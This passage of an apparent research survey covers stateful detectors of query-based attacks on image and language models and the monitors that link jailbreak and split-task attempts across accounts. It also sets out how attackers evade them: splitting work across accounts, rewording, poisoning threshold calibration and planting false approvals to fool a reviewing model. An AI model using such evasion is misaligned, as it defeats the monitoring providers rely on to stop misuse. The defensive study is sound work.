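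People can also work slowly, as in the malware clusters at Anubis that spanned months. Keeping one day of submissions may be enough to stop a program partway through its attack, but finding slower families requires an archive that goes back months. Blacklight's fingerprints wouldn't work for that archive, because the system changes a secret value used to compute them at each reset, so old and new fingerprints no longer match. A defender who wants to do both needs a second, more stable fingerprint or an embedding for the archive.

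### The first stateful detector

The simplest way to compare two pictures is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and calculate the length of the difference. Chen and colleagues rejected this method because harmless-looking edits produce large differences. Adding 0.05 to each of the 3,072 numbers in one of their test images, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens it slightly but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77. A detector based on pixel distance would have counted two pictures as similar only if they were less than 5.07 apart, so an attacker could cover more than half that distance with a change that few people would notice.

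They trained an encoder instead, a neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. They began with a small network that had learned to recognise the ten kinds of object in the collection, replaced its last layer, and continued training on pairs of pictures. Half of the pairs consisted of a picture and an altered copy of it, for instance rotated, shifted or brightened. The others consisted of two different pictures. Training reduced this quantity, known as a contrastive loss:

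loss = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a picture and its altered copy, e₃ and e₄ are those of two different pictures, and m is the minimum distance wanted between different pictures. Chen and colleagues set m² to 10. If the copy is at a distance of 1 from its original, the first part adds 1 to the loss. If the two different pictures are only 2 apart, the second part adds 10 − 4 = 6. Once they are more than √10, or about 3.2, apart, it adds nothing. The encoder therefore learns to pull copies towards their originals and to push different pictures apart until they reach that distance.

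The detector averages the distances from each new encoding to the 50 nearest in the same account's history, and flags the query if that average falls below the threshold. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same detector against people trying to make a model do a different job, explains the procedure with three neighbours instead of 50. The first three queries, a, b and c, only fill the memory. If the threshold is 1 and the next query, d, is at distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 from them, the average is 0.6, so the detector flags d and clears the memory. Queries e, f and g fill it again, so the next query the detector can judge is h. If d had passed, the detector would have compared e with the nearest three of the four earlier queries.

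With k neighbours, the detector can flag at most one query in k + 1. Increasing k delays the earliest possible alarm but allows a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50 because the threshold rose steeply up to about that value and only slightly beyond it.

Researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs. An attack called NES, which estimates a direction of improvement from many nearby samples, always succeeded, but it needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 flags. The Boundary Attack, which follows the border between two labels, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 flags. The detector flagged both attacks about once every 51 queries, which is almost as often as its design allowed. If each flag had closed the attacker's account, the Boundary Attack would have required hundreds of accounts and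 NES would have required thousands.

The encoder helped most when attackers tried to disguise their queries. With large changes in brightness, the NES attack set off 481 flags when the defender used the encoder and only 60 when it used pixel distance. With smaller changes, the two did about equally well, with 264 and 263 flags.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because attacks have become much shorter. A detector that can flag one query in 51 has only one chance to catch an attack that succeeds after 63 queries. The design was also slow. When Li and colleagues pooled a million small images from all users into one memory, the detector took 12 seconds to check each new query on a desktop computer, compared with 50 milliseconds for the image classifier itself.

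### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight looks for exact matches between small pieces of pictures, which a computer can find much faster than near neighbours. It first quantises the picture by replacing each pixel value, from 0 to 255, with the number of the 50-wide band it falls into. It then lays the rows of pixels end to end and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A one-way hash turns each run into a code that reveals nothing obvious about the run and changes completely if any value in it changes. A CIFAR-10 picture yields 3,053 codes. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as the picture's fingerprint and flags the picture if any stored fingerprint shares more than 25 of them. It also mixes secret random values into the pixels and hashes so outsiders cannot compute the codes.

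The example below uses eight-pixel pictures, runs of three values and invented hashes. The fingerprint is the three largest hashes, and two shared hashes are enough for a flag.

| | Picture A | Picture B, the next version of A | Picture C, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 61, 118, 130, 207, 213, 90, 34 | 15, 58, 121, 127, 204, 216, 93, 52 | 201, 44, 160, 75, 75, 20, 140, 230 |
| Bands | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 0 | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 1 | 4 0 3 1 1 0 2 4 |
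| Hashes of the six runs | 4127, 9053, 7318, 2264, 8840, 6592 | 4127, 9053, 7318, 2264, 8840, 9571 | 5120, 8302, 1177, 9414, 3668, 7045 |
| Fingerprint | 9053, 8840, 7318 | 9571, 9053, 8840 | 9414, 8302, 7045 |
| Hashes shared with A | | 2 | 0 |

The attacker changed all eight pixels, but only the last one crossed into another band, which changed one of the six runs. That run's new hash was large enough to replace 7318 in the fingerprint, but 9053 and 8840 remained, so Blacklight flags B. Keeping the largest hashes works like drawing a random sample, except that the same picture always gives the same sample.

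Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for each hash, the stored pictures that contain it, so it can find the match without comparing B with every stored picture. It looks up B's hashes, finds A under two of them, and counts two shared hashes. The lookup time hardly depends on how many fingerprints are stored. With a million stored, a CIFAR-10 picture took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

Li and colleagues also calculated how likely two pictures are to match. If each picture has N hashes, of which D differ between the two, and the fingerprint keeps S of them, the chance that more than T agree is at most

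Σ C(N − D, j) · C(D, S − j) / C(N, S), summed over j from T + 1 to S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance of drawing more than T shared hashes when drawing S at random, and Li and colleagues found that real pictures followed it closely. With Blacklight's settings for CIFAR-10, the formula gives almost 1 if a quarter of the hashes differ, 0.44 if half do, and about 3 in 100,000 if three quarters do. Even that last figure is too high for a large memory. A million stored pictures that each shared a quarter of their hashes with the new one would produce about 30 chance matches. If they shared only a tenth, there would be practically none. Blacklight therefore depends on ordinary pictures having very few identical runs. Plain backgrounds weaken that assumption, and for handwritten digits on black, Li and colleagues lengthened the runs from 20 values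 to 50.

In tests of eight attacks on four image collections, Blacklight caught every run of every attack, usually within two to eight queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took longer, between 18 and 42 queries on average, because it starts from a different picture and makes small steps only later.

The false positive rates are harder to judge. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection. Li and colleagues also downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words. Blacklight flagged the same share of these on average, though the rate varied from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It flagged 1.74% of more than half a million frames from YouTube videos. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches, but they used a memory of only 50 queries.

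Li and colleagues first removed exact duplicates, which averaged about 1,000 of the 80,000 Flickr pictures per search word. Counting them would have raised the share of flagged images from 0.37% to about 1.7%. If a live service always gives the same answer to the same picture, an exact repeat teaches an attacker very little, so a defender can reasonably log it without treating it as a new version.

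### Perceptual hashes and learned encoders

Perceptual hashes are fingerprints that stay similar when a picture still looks the same to people. They tolerate larger changes than Blacklight does, which helps in finding copies of a banned photograph but causes problems in detecting refinement. When Li and colleagues tried dhash, a common perceptual hash, it flagged over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the video frames. Harmless frames of the same scene look alike, so the hash matched them as it was designed to.

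Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), in *PIHA*, designed a perceptual hash specifically for query-based attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) lists its steps. PIHA blurs the picture slightly to remove fine noise, then keeps only the hue of each pixel, discarding brightness and saturation. It adds up the hues in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. A uniform change in brightness should therefore make little difference, but black-and-white photographs have no hue and would give the method little information.

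*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returns to embeddings, using the image encoder from CLIP, a model already trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only 20 extra inputs that the encoder reads with each picture. As in the 2019 detector, training brings the embeddings of altered copies of the same photograph closer together. *AdvQDet* adds a new step, which computes adversarial changes to those copies and trains the encoder to keep the results close too. The detector compares each query with the stored queries of all users by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It flags a query if its similarity to any stored query is above 0.95 for small pictures, or 0.9 for larger ones.

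Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on five image collections and compared three detectors, each with a memory shared by all users.

| Detector | Attacks caught within 3 queries | Within 5 queries | Average number of queries until detection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 49% | 50% | 27.1 | 1% |
| PIHA | 32% | 39% | 51.0 | 5% |
| AdvQDet | 97% | 99% | 2.7 | 0% |

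The gap is smaller than it looks in some respects. Blacklight usually needed seven to eleven queries to detect three of the seven attacks, so it scored close to zero on the five-query test, but it still stopped all three. Its average is high mainly because it took about 240 to 300 queries to detect the Boundary Attack on larger pictures. Li and colleagues had measured 42 for that attack on ImageNet, so the attack's settings evidently matter a great deal.

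A more serious problem is that the comparison gives no false positive rates. A detector that flagged every picture after the first would have ranked highest. Wang and colleagues used the thresholds that Blacklight's and PIHA's designers had chosen, but they didn't show that the three detectors would raise equally many false alarms at those settings. Hooda and colleagues compared Blacklight and PIHA at equal false positive rates and found that PIHA caught more on small pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues ranked it below Blacklight.

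AdvQDet shows that a learned encoder can be fast. A single graphics card compared one embedding with a million others in 2.6 to 8.3 milliseconds, depending on numerical precision. Storing 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 191 gigabytes, or half that at the lower precision.

### Comparing texts

The cheapest way to compare two prompts is to count the word sequences they share. Jaccard similarity divides the number of sequences that occur in both texts by the number that occur in at least one:

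J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "please water the plants on the balcony every morning" and "please water the plants on the balcony every evening" each contain seven three-word sequences. They share the first six and differ in the last, which makes eight distinct sequences, so J = 6/8 = 0.75. The sentence "give the balcony flowers a drink at the start of each day" means much the same as the first, but they have no three-word sequence in common, so J = 0.

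J is also low when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose somebody puts the first sentence, word for word, into a story of 200 words. The story has 198 three-word sequences, and J falls to 7/198, or about 0.04. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text instead gives 7/7 = 1. This measure, called containment, is better for finding an old request inside new text, though it also matches any two texts that quote the same short passage.

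Embeddings can place the two sentences about the balcony close together because the model has learned that they mean similar things. How each method works mostly determines what it is likely to catch, but the results for embeddings also depend on what the model has learned.

| Change between versions | Shared word sequences | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| A few words replaced | Usually catch it | Usually catch it |
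| Complete paraphrase | Miss it | Often catch it |
| Translation | Miss it | Catch it if the model places languages together |
| New story around the same request | Catch it by containment if the request keeps its wording | May miss it, since the story makes up most of the text |
| Same story around a new request | Catch the shared story | Catch the shared story but may hide that the request has changed |

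A defender can reduce the wrapper problem by cutting long prompts into overlapping passages and embedding each one. A two-sentence request then gets its own embedding, regardless of the text around it. This multiplies the number of records and creates more chances for false matches. Harmless users who ask about the same thing, such as a class of students with the same homework, also produce prompts with similar embeddings.

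Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to text by replacing each word with its embedding before quantising and hashing. They tested it on film reviews against three attacks that try to change a classifier's verdict. Blacklight caught all three at the second query and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary reviews. Without a defence, these attacks needed between about 540 and 4,600 queries, and they leave most of each review in place. The result is encouraging for detecting attacks that replace words in a fixed text, but it is little evidence of how well Blacklight would detect people who rewrite a whole jailbreak. Clustering by wording left many *LLMail-Inject* e-mails ungrouped, which is a reason for caution about such rewrites. It seems sensible to use both kinds of measure, with word sequences as a fast first check.

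### Setting a threshold from ordinary traffic

Chen and colleagues set their threshold with shuffled training pictures. A service with real traffic can set a better one by replaying some weeks of past submissions through the detector in their original order, with as large a memory as the detector will have in operation. The detector records how similar each submission is to its closest match, and the defender sets the threshold so that only a tolerable share of submissions exceeds it. If a service receives a million prompts a day and its staff can review 200, the threshold should flag 0.02% of prompts.

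The original order matters because users send similar things in bursts. Someone editing a photograph may upload five drafts in ten minutes, and shuffling the traffic scatters those drafts among other users' pictures. If the detector keeps a separate history for each account, the replay has to do the same.

Any attacks in past traffic distort the threshold. Suppose 0.2% of the replayed requests belong to attacks and the defender sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of all requests. Even a measure that ranked every attack above every harmless request would then miss half of the attacks. Defenders can reduce this distortion by inspecting the highest-scoring matches by hand and removing the obvious attacks before setting the threshold.

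A low rate of false flags per request can still affect a large share of accounts. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, and false flags occur independently, a harmless account that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would soon lose many of its busiest customers. The total number of false flags can also be large. Li and colleagues put the load on Facebook's content moderation at 300 million images a day, and wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would produce 300,000 false flags a day.

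The right threshold also depends on how much attackers can change between versions. When Li and colleagues let the Boundary Attack alter pictures four times as strongly as usual, Blacklight caught only 40% of the attacks. Flagging images with more than 15 matching hashes, instead of more than 25, raised this to 95%, but also raised the share of harmless images flagged from about zero to 0.74%. For another attack, HopSkipJump, at the same strength, detection stayed at 40% after the change. Each detection rate comes from only 20 runs.

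### A limit on detection, and how much it limits

Hooda and colleagues asked whether theory can say how good the exchange between detection and false positives can ever be. In their model, a picture x is a list of d numbers, and a function H turns it into features. The detector flags a picture if its features lie within a distance τ of those of an earlier one. The attacker takes an ordinary picture and adds random noise δ, drawn for each of the d numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation β. The main assumption is that H stretches and shrinks distances only within fixed limits:

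K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The detector catches the noisy copy only if the features have moved by τ or less, and given the lower limit, that requires ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L. A larger τ therefore allows the detector to catch stronger noise. But two ordinary pictures that are closer together than τ/K_U are certain to match as well, so a larger τ also means more false matches. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures and α the share of pairs of ordinary pictures that match. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be much larger than its average, then shows that τ is at most K_U · M/(1 − α). Together, these give

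detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α).

Since δ is normally distributed, this probability equals γ(d/2, R²/2β²)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The detector's chance of catching the noise is at most the chance that the noise is shorter than R, and R shrinks as the defender tolerates fewer false matches.

This limit hardly restricts the detection of realistic attacks. The length of the noise is nearly always close to β√d. For CIFAR-10 pictures, √d is about 55, so noise with β = 0.01 has a length of about 0.55. If two ordinary pictures are 15 apart on average, the limit at this noise level is practically 1, which permits perfect detection. It starts to matter only when β reaches about 0.27, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times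 closer together than ordinary pictures. The false match rate α also has little effect, since raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases R by less than 1%.

The main assumption also fits real detectors poorly. An encoder that reduces 3,072 numbers to 256 must give nearly the same features to some different pictures. K_L is then zero or close to it, R becomes very large, and the limit again rules out only detection rates above 1. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight and PIHA do not meet the continuity condition, and they estimated the stretching by experiment instead.

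Their measurements are more useful to a defender than the theorem. They calculated false matches among up to a million pictures and how often noisy copies of 100 pictures were detected. For both detectors, catching more of the noisy copies always meant accepting more false matches. Stronger noise made this trade-off worse, but it also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to move in.

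The ratio K_U/K_L can help in choosing a measure. Pixel distance treats all changes of the same size alike, so its ratio is 1. A good measure shrinks the changes that an attacker can make without spoiling the sample and stretches the differences between unrelated submissions. Hooda and colleagues link PIHA's better results to its more uneven stretching. But a high ratio only raises the limit on how well a measure can detect attacks, and an encoder that stretched the wrong differences would have a high ratio and detect very little.

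Their false positive rate also applies to pairs of pictures, whereas a working detector compares each new submission with everything in its memory. If one pair in a million matches by chance and the memory holds a million independent records, about 63% of harmless submissions will match something. To keep false flags at 0.1% of requests, the chance match rate must be no higher than about one pair in a billion. A defender choosing between measures should therefore test each one with a full memory of ordinary traffic, set the thresholds so that every measure raises the same number of false flags a day, and then compare how many attacks each catches.

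## Linking versions sent from different accounts

If a defender keeps a separate history for each account, the detector never compares submissions sent from different accounts, so even the best similarity measure cannot link them. Attackers can exploit this much more easily now that attacks take fewer queries. Chen and colleagues' detector does not examine an account's first 50 queries. To stay within that limit, an average Boundary Attack would have needed about 295 accounts, while an average Square Attack needs only two.

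Defenders have three main ways to link the versions in such a family. They can compare all submissions in one shared store, look for payment, device or network details that the accounts have in common, or group submissions by content and assess each group as a whole. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that imperfect grouping leads to two kinds of error. Splitting an attack across several histories can let it pass, while merging harmless requests from unrelated users can make them look like an attack.

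| Way of linking | Splits one family when | Merges unrelated users when |
|---|---|---|
| One shared store | A version differs too much from the earlier ones, or the store no longer holds them | Strangers submit nearly the same thing |
| Payment, device or network data | The accounts share none of these | A household shares a tablet, or an office shares an internet address |
| Grouping by content | New wording puts a version into another group | Many people ask about the same subject |

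### One store for all users

*MalProtect* (2023) describes a stateful defence for malware detectors that keeps a single query history for all users, because an attacker can open many accounts to get around a defence that tracks each account separately. When the history is full, each new query replaces the oldest, so the evidence never disappears all at once. Blacklight also pools the fingerprints of all users' queries, and neither defence relies on identifying who is behind an account.

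A match shows only that two submissions are alike, and hundreds of employees may upload the same company logo. Pooling users' submissions can also leak information. If a service refuses a harmless picture only because somebody else sent a similar one, the sender can learn something about the other person's upload. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) warns that combining all users' queries can open side channels of this general kind.

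### Payment, device and network data

Two accounts that use the same bank card are probably connected, even if their submissions look nothing alike. Most other shared details are much weaker evidence. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) use two fraud cases at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company where they work, to show how a company can combine many weak signs.

In one case, fraudsters opened thousands of accounts and used promotional codes to pay for fake trips with colluding drivers. At the height of the fraud, tens of thousands of customers used promotions on a single day, but only about 16% of them were fraudsters, so blocking everyone who had used one would have mostly affected honest customers. Instead, He and Loh counted promotional trips for each driver and looked for drivers with far too many.

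Let p be the share of all trips that use a promotion, t the number of trips a driver made, and s the number of those that used one. With only a few trips, the ratio s/t says little, so the method first pulls it towards the average:

adjusted share = (s + M·p) / (t + M)

Here M is the average number of trips per driver. The score then measures how far the adjusted share lies above normal, taking into account the number of trips:

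z = (adjusted share − p) / √(p(1 − p)/t)

Suppose 5% of all trips use a promotion and drivers average 50 trips. A driver with 180 promotional trips out of 200 has an adjusted share of 182.5/250 = 0.73 and a score of about 44. A driver with two trips, both promotional, has an adjusted share of 4.5/52 ≈ 0.09 and a score of about 0.2. In quiet periods, no driver or merchant in He and Loh's tests scored above about 30.

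At a threshold of 10, the method flagged 3,650 customers through 84 drivers. Of these customers, 91% were fraudsters, including nearly all of the 3,337 that Grab's staff had confirmed. A threshold of 40 raised the share of fraudsters to almost 94% but missed about a tenth of them. He and Loh later ranked drivers simply by number of promotional trips and got the same drivers as with the threshold of 40. In a case this blatant, the improvement came from grouping customers by driver, not from the formula.

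Fraudulent accounts can be linked through a common recipient because the money has to end up somewhere, and recruiting many drivers or merchants to receive it is expensive. A person refining a prompt only needs an answer, so their accounts needn't lead to a common recipient. They may still reuse devices or cards to save money, but a defender can't count on it. One of Grab's signals flags suspicious devices, including those shared by several accounts. It applied to only 25% of the known fraudsters in the promotion case and 56% in a second case involving stolen credit cards.

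Fake accounts may not be linked by friendships either. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network. Earlier detectors relied on fake accounts befriending each other and forming tight groups, but more than 70% of those on Renren had no connection to another fake account.

Metadata can also link the wrong people. Relatives share devices, and everyone behind an office or university network may appear under one internet address. To link accounts this way, a provider has to keep and compare personal data about all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. At Grab, only authorised employees analyse the data, inside the company's own systems. A person investigates alerts, and customers can appeal against a block. These rules limit the harm from a wrong link, but the company still collects the data. A provider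 could reduce the intrusion by searching for similar content first and comparing payment or device data only for accounts in a suspicious group.

### Grouping by content and timing

According to *TeleTwin* (2026), most methods for finding coordinated accounts on social media look for surface overlap, such as identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or posts made at nearly the same time. Language models make this overlap easy to avoid by giving each account its own wording.

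Some attackers don't bother to vary their prompts between accounts. Khilar cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, about a campaign to copy its model. More than 3,500 accounts exchanged over 151 million messages with the model in three months. Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt.

Timing can help link accounts when the wording of their submissions differs. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) first looks for periods when overall activity seems distorted, then checks which accounts repeatedly take part in them. A single appearance is weak evidence, and busy accounts will appear in many suspicious periods by chance, so each account has to be compared with equally active ones.

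### Adding up suspicion across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests by content while a service is running. The monitor is designed to catch splitting attacks in which each part of a hacking task comes from a different account.

A language model first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based on the conversation so far. The monitor then computes an embedding, e, of that conversation and finds the existing cluster j whose centre, cⱼ, has the largest inner product with it. This inner product, ⟨e, cⱼ⟩, measures how closely the two embeddings align. If it is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise, the request joins cluster j and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. Comparing a request with a few thousand centres takes far less computation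 than comparing it with every stored conversation or regrouping all of them each time.

The monitor keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster, without duplicates. When enough of them have high scores and the highest scores add up to more than a set total, a second language model examines them together. The second model also reviews any request that looks suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough for an immediate refusal. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the monitor refuses any request that scores 0.90 or more and calls for joint review when a cluster holds three conversations above 0.40 whose scores add up to at least 1.50.

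| Request from | Score | Sum of the cluster's three highest scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.45 | 0.45 | Allowed |
| Account B | 0.20 | 0.65 | Allowed |
| Account C | 0.55 | 1.20 | Allowed |
| Account D | 0.60 | 1.60 | Joint review |

None of the four requests would have caused a refusal on its own. The reviewing model receives the most suspicious conversations, each with a session identifier, and decides whether to allow the current request. Brown and colleagues instructed it to treat similar activity in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. The model also has to allow requests that mention security flaws but don't form an offensive pattern.

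To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues inserted 50 distributed attacks at random points in records of ordinary coding and web tasks. They repeated this five times with new samples of ordinary traffic. The attacks were hacking exercises, which the test's rules treated as forbidden. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. They compared the monitor's results with those of a standard monitor that used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

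| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At another setting, with 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the new monitor's time to detect was 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. The claim that it catches attacks about 30% earlier is based on these figures. Brown and colleagues counted the full length of a missed attack as its time to detect, so the improvement reflects both catching more attacks and catching them sooner. The new monitor caught 85% of attacks at this setting but refused 4.3% of harmless conversations. Few services could accept that refusal rate, although the standard monitor would have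 had to refuse 9% to catch as many attacks.

The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic because the monitor sends few requests to the second model. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show by how much, because its upper and lower halves have different rates of false refusals. On a large service, attack conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, so the advantage there could be smaller than in any of these tests.

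### What the attackers reused

Brown and colleagues then had six red-teamers (people who attack a system with permission) spend two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. The red-teamers could see the suspicion scores and how the monitor had grouped their requests. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised Brown and colleagues. People refining a jailbreak reused variants of it in new sessions, even after switching user names, so the reviewing model received several versions instead of one. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off as the conversation grew longer.

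This is the study's most direct evidence about refinement, because people were changing their attacks in response to a live defence. However, it comes from six people who could start with an empty copy of the monitor's memory. Those copies probably contained little ordinary traffic that could have hidden their versions. Real attackers would also know much less about the monitor and have more reason to keep their accounts separate.

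The exercise exposed both kinds of grouping error. Changes in vocabulary could split one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues made the monitor check several related clusters at once and pass on only the most suspicious distinct conversations. Some red-teamers also tried to mislead the reviewing model by planting false approvals in their text, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions.

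### Finding a group by its queries alone

Khilar studied a harder case, in which the provider can't link the accounts through payment, device or network data and has only their queries. The attackers are trying to copy a chatbot, and each account sends no more queries than a typical user, so the provider can detect the campaign only from what the accounts have in common.

A monitor can always find some group of accounts that seem to act together. Ordinary users coordinate too, as when a homework deadline leads hundreds of students to ask about the same problems. The monitor can therefore detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users in the same week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive ordinary group exceeds in only 1% of weeks,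 and the monitor detects campaigns that score higher.

No monitor can distinguish a campaign from an ordinary group that behaves exactly like it. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the chance of detecting the campaign is at most α/π. For example, if a matching group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in one week in a hundred, it can detect at most 10% of such campaigns.

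When the campaign differs slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can add up evidence over time. The best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D measures how strongly one week's scores distinguish the campaign from ordinary traffic. With α at 1%, that is about 4.6 weeks if D = 1 and about 18 weeks if D = 0.25.

Khilar's monitor summarises the topics in each account's queries and measures how they differ from traffic in the previous four weeks. The most robust version uses only the direction of the difference, not its size. For example, two numbers could describe each account's unusual interest in mathematics and in chemistry. Several accounts in a campaign have (4, 0), while a student who asks only about chemistry has (0, 9). If the attackers mix ordinary prompts into their queries, their numbers shrink to (2, 0), and a detector that looks for large differences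 will flag the student. But the attackers' accounts still all point in the same direction, which is different from the student's.

The data came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Khilar treated each internet address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages, adding simulated campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data not used in development.

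In those weeks, three versions of the monitor caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns and raised false alarms in about 2% of weekly samples without a campaign. Methods that judge each account separately had caught almost none in the development weeks. When the attackers mixed in ordinary prompts, the version that compares directions caught 50% to 96% of campaigns, depending on the set-up, and the other two caught none.

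These results depend on the campaigns making up a large part of the traffic. The 50 accounts were 14% to 50% of each weekly sample, but would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor both detected campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. In one set of tests, the attackers' accounts would still have scored above the threshold as a group, but the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts.

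The monitor works much better when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts (15 of 50), Khilar added the 50 accounts whose queries were most closely related to theirs, and this recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. This test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold. If the 50 added accounts did not include the 15 known ones, at least 15 of them belonged to innocent users, because only 35 attackers were left to find. A provider could use such a list to decide which accounts to examine, but not to close accounts automatically.

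The monitor also doesn't identify a group's purpose. Harmless teams that ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts set off the direction-based version every time in the later weeks. Khilar suggests a more active check, in which the provider slows down a suspected group at random times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work, but legitimate teams with backup accounts also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time. The check could also take three months, during which any innocent users in the group would have slower service.

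### Misleading the calibration

The provider learns from past weeks what ordinary coordination looks like, and an attacker can influence those weeks. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew slowly during the period used to set the monitor's thresholds. By the time the campaign reached full size, the monitor had partly learned to treat it as normal. In the 17 later weeks, this reduced the direction-based version's detection rate from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions' rates to 2% or below.

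As with a similarity threshold set from past traffic, attack samples that make up more than 1% of the record can determine the threshold at a 1% false alarm rate. In the development weeks, using a reference copy frozen before the campaign began raised one version's detection rate from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%. Ordinary traffic also changes, so an old reference gradually becomes less accurate. By Khilar's measure, accounts were 1.14 times as coordinated as they would have been by chance in the development weeks, and 2.22 times in the later weeks.

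### When the records cannot identify the group

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) examines what even a perfect monitor could do about split tasks. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one harmless-looking part of a program. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who each need one part. The provider's records are the same in both cases, so analyzing them can't reveal which is true. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the monitor would need to know where the answers go.

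A provider can still defend against this if ordinary requests for these parts come from long-standing accounts it recognises, because it can then be suspicious of new ones. In the researchers' calculations, such a provider could stop every attack that made only one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same parts. The grouping signal disappears if ordinary users also send those requests through new accounts that look just like the attacker's. Stopping every attack then meant blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests.

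Retrying makes an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a probability a of passing, the chance that at least one of R independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − a)ᴿ. Even if the provider blocks half of all attempts, an attacker who tries five times gets a particular part about 97% of the time. Retries also help the attacker when accounts are recognisable, which otherwise favours the provider. If the provider may block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests in that case, attacks succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

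The researchers tested their own adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor on 91 programming tasks, along with harmless requests for the same parts. When they limited how many harmless requests the monitor could block, it stopped no attacks. Its scores separated requests for the relevant parts from unrelated traffic very well, but couldn't distinguish an attacker's request from a stranger's request for the same thing.

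The two studies are compatible. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary work that mostly differed from them in content, whereas the later researchers deliberately supplied harmless requests that matched the attack. How well such a monitor works in practice depends on how many innocent users want the same things as the attacker, which neither study measured on a live service.

To link versions sent from different accounts, a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, such as a reliable identity check, a payment record or an account's reputation. It can also make new accounts costly or limit how many requests each can send. These measures make the service harder to access for people who have no bank card or have good reasons to stay anonymous. The study also mentions privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let users prove that they meet a condition without revealing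 who they are.

### How much of this applies to refinement

Successive versions of an attack should usually be easier to link than the parts of a split task, because the versions tend to resemble each other. The defender also doesn't need to find out who will combine the answers, because the attacker needs only one successful version. If the monitor recognises the family of versions, it can refuse the next one, whichever account sends it.

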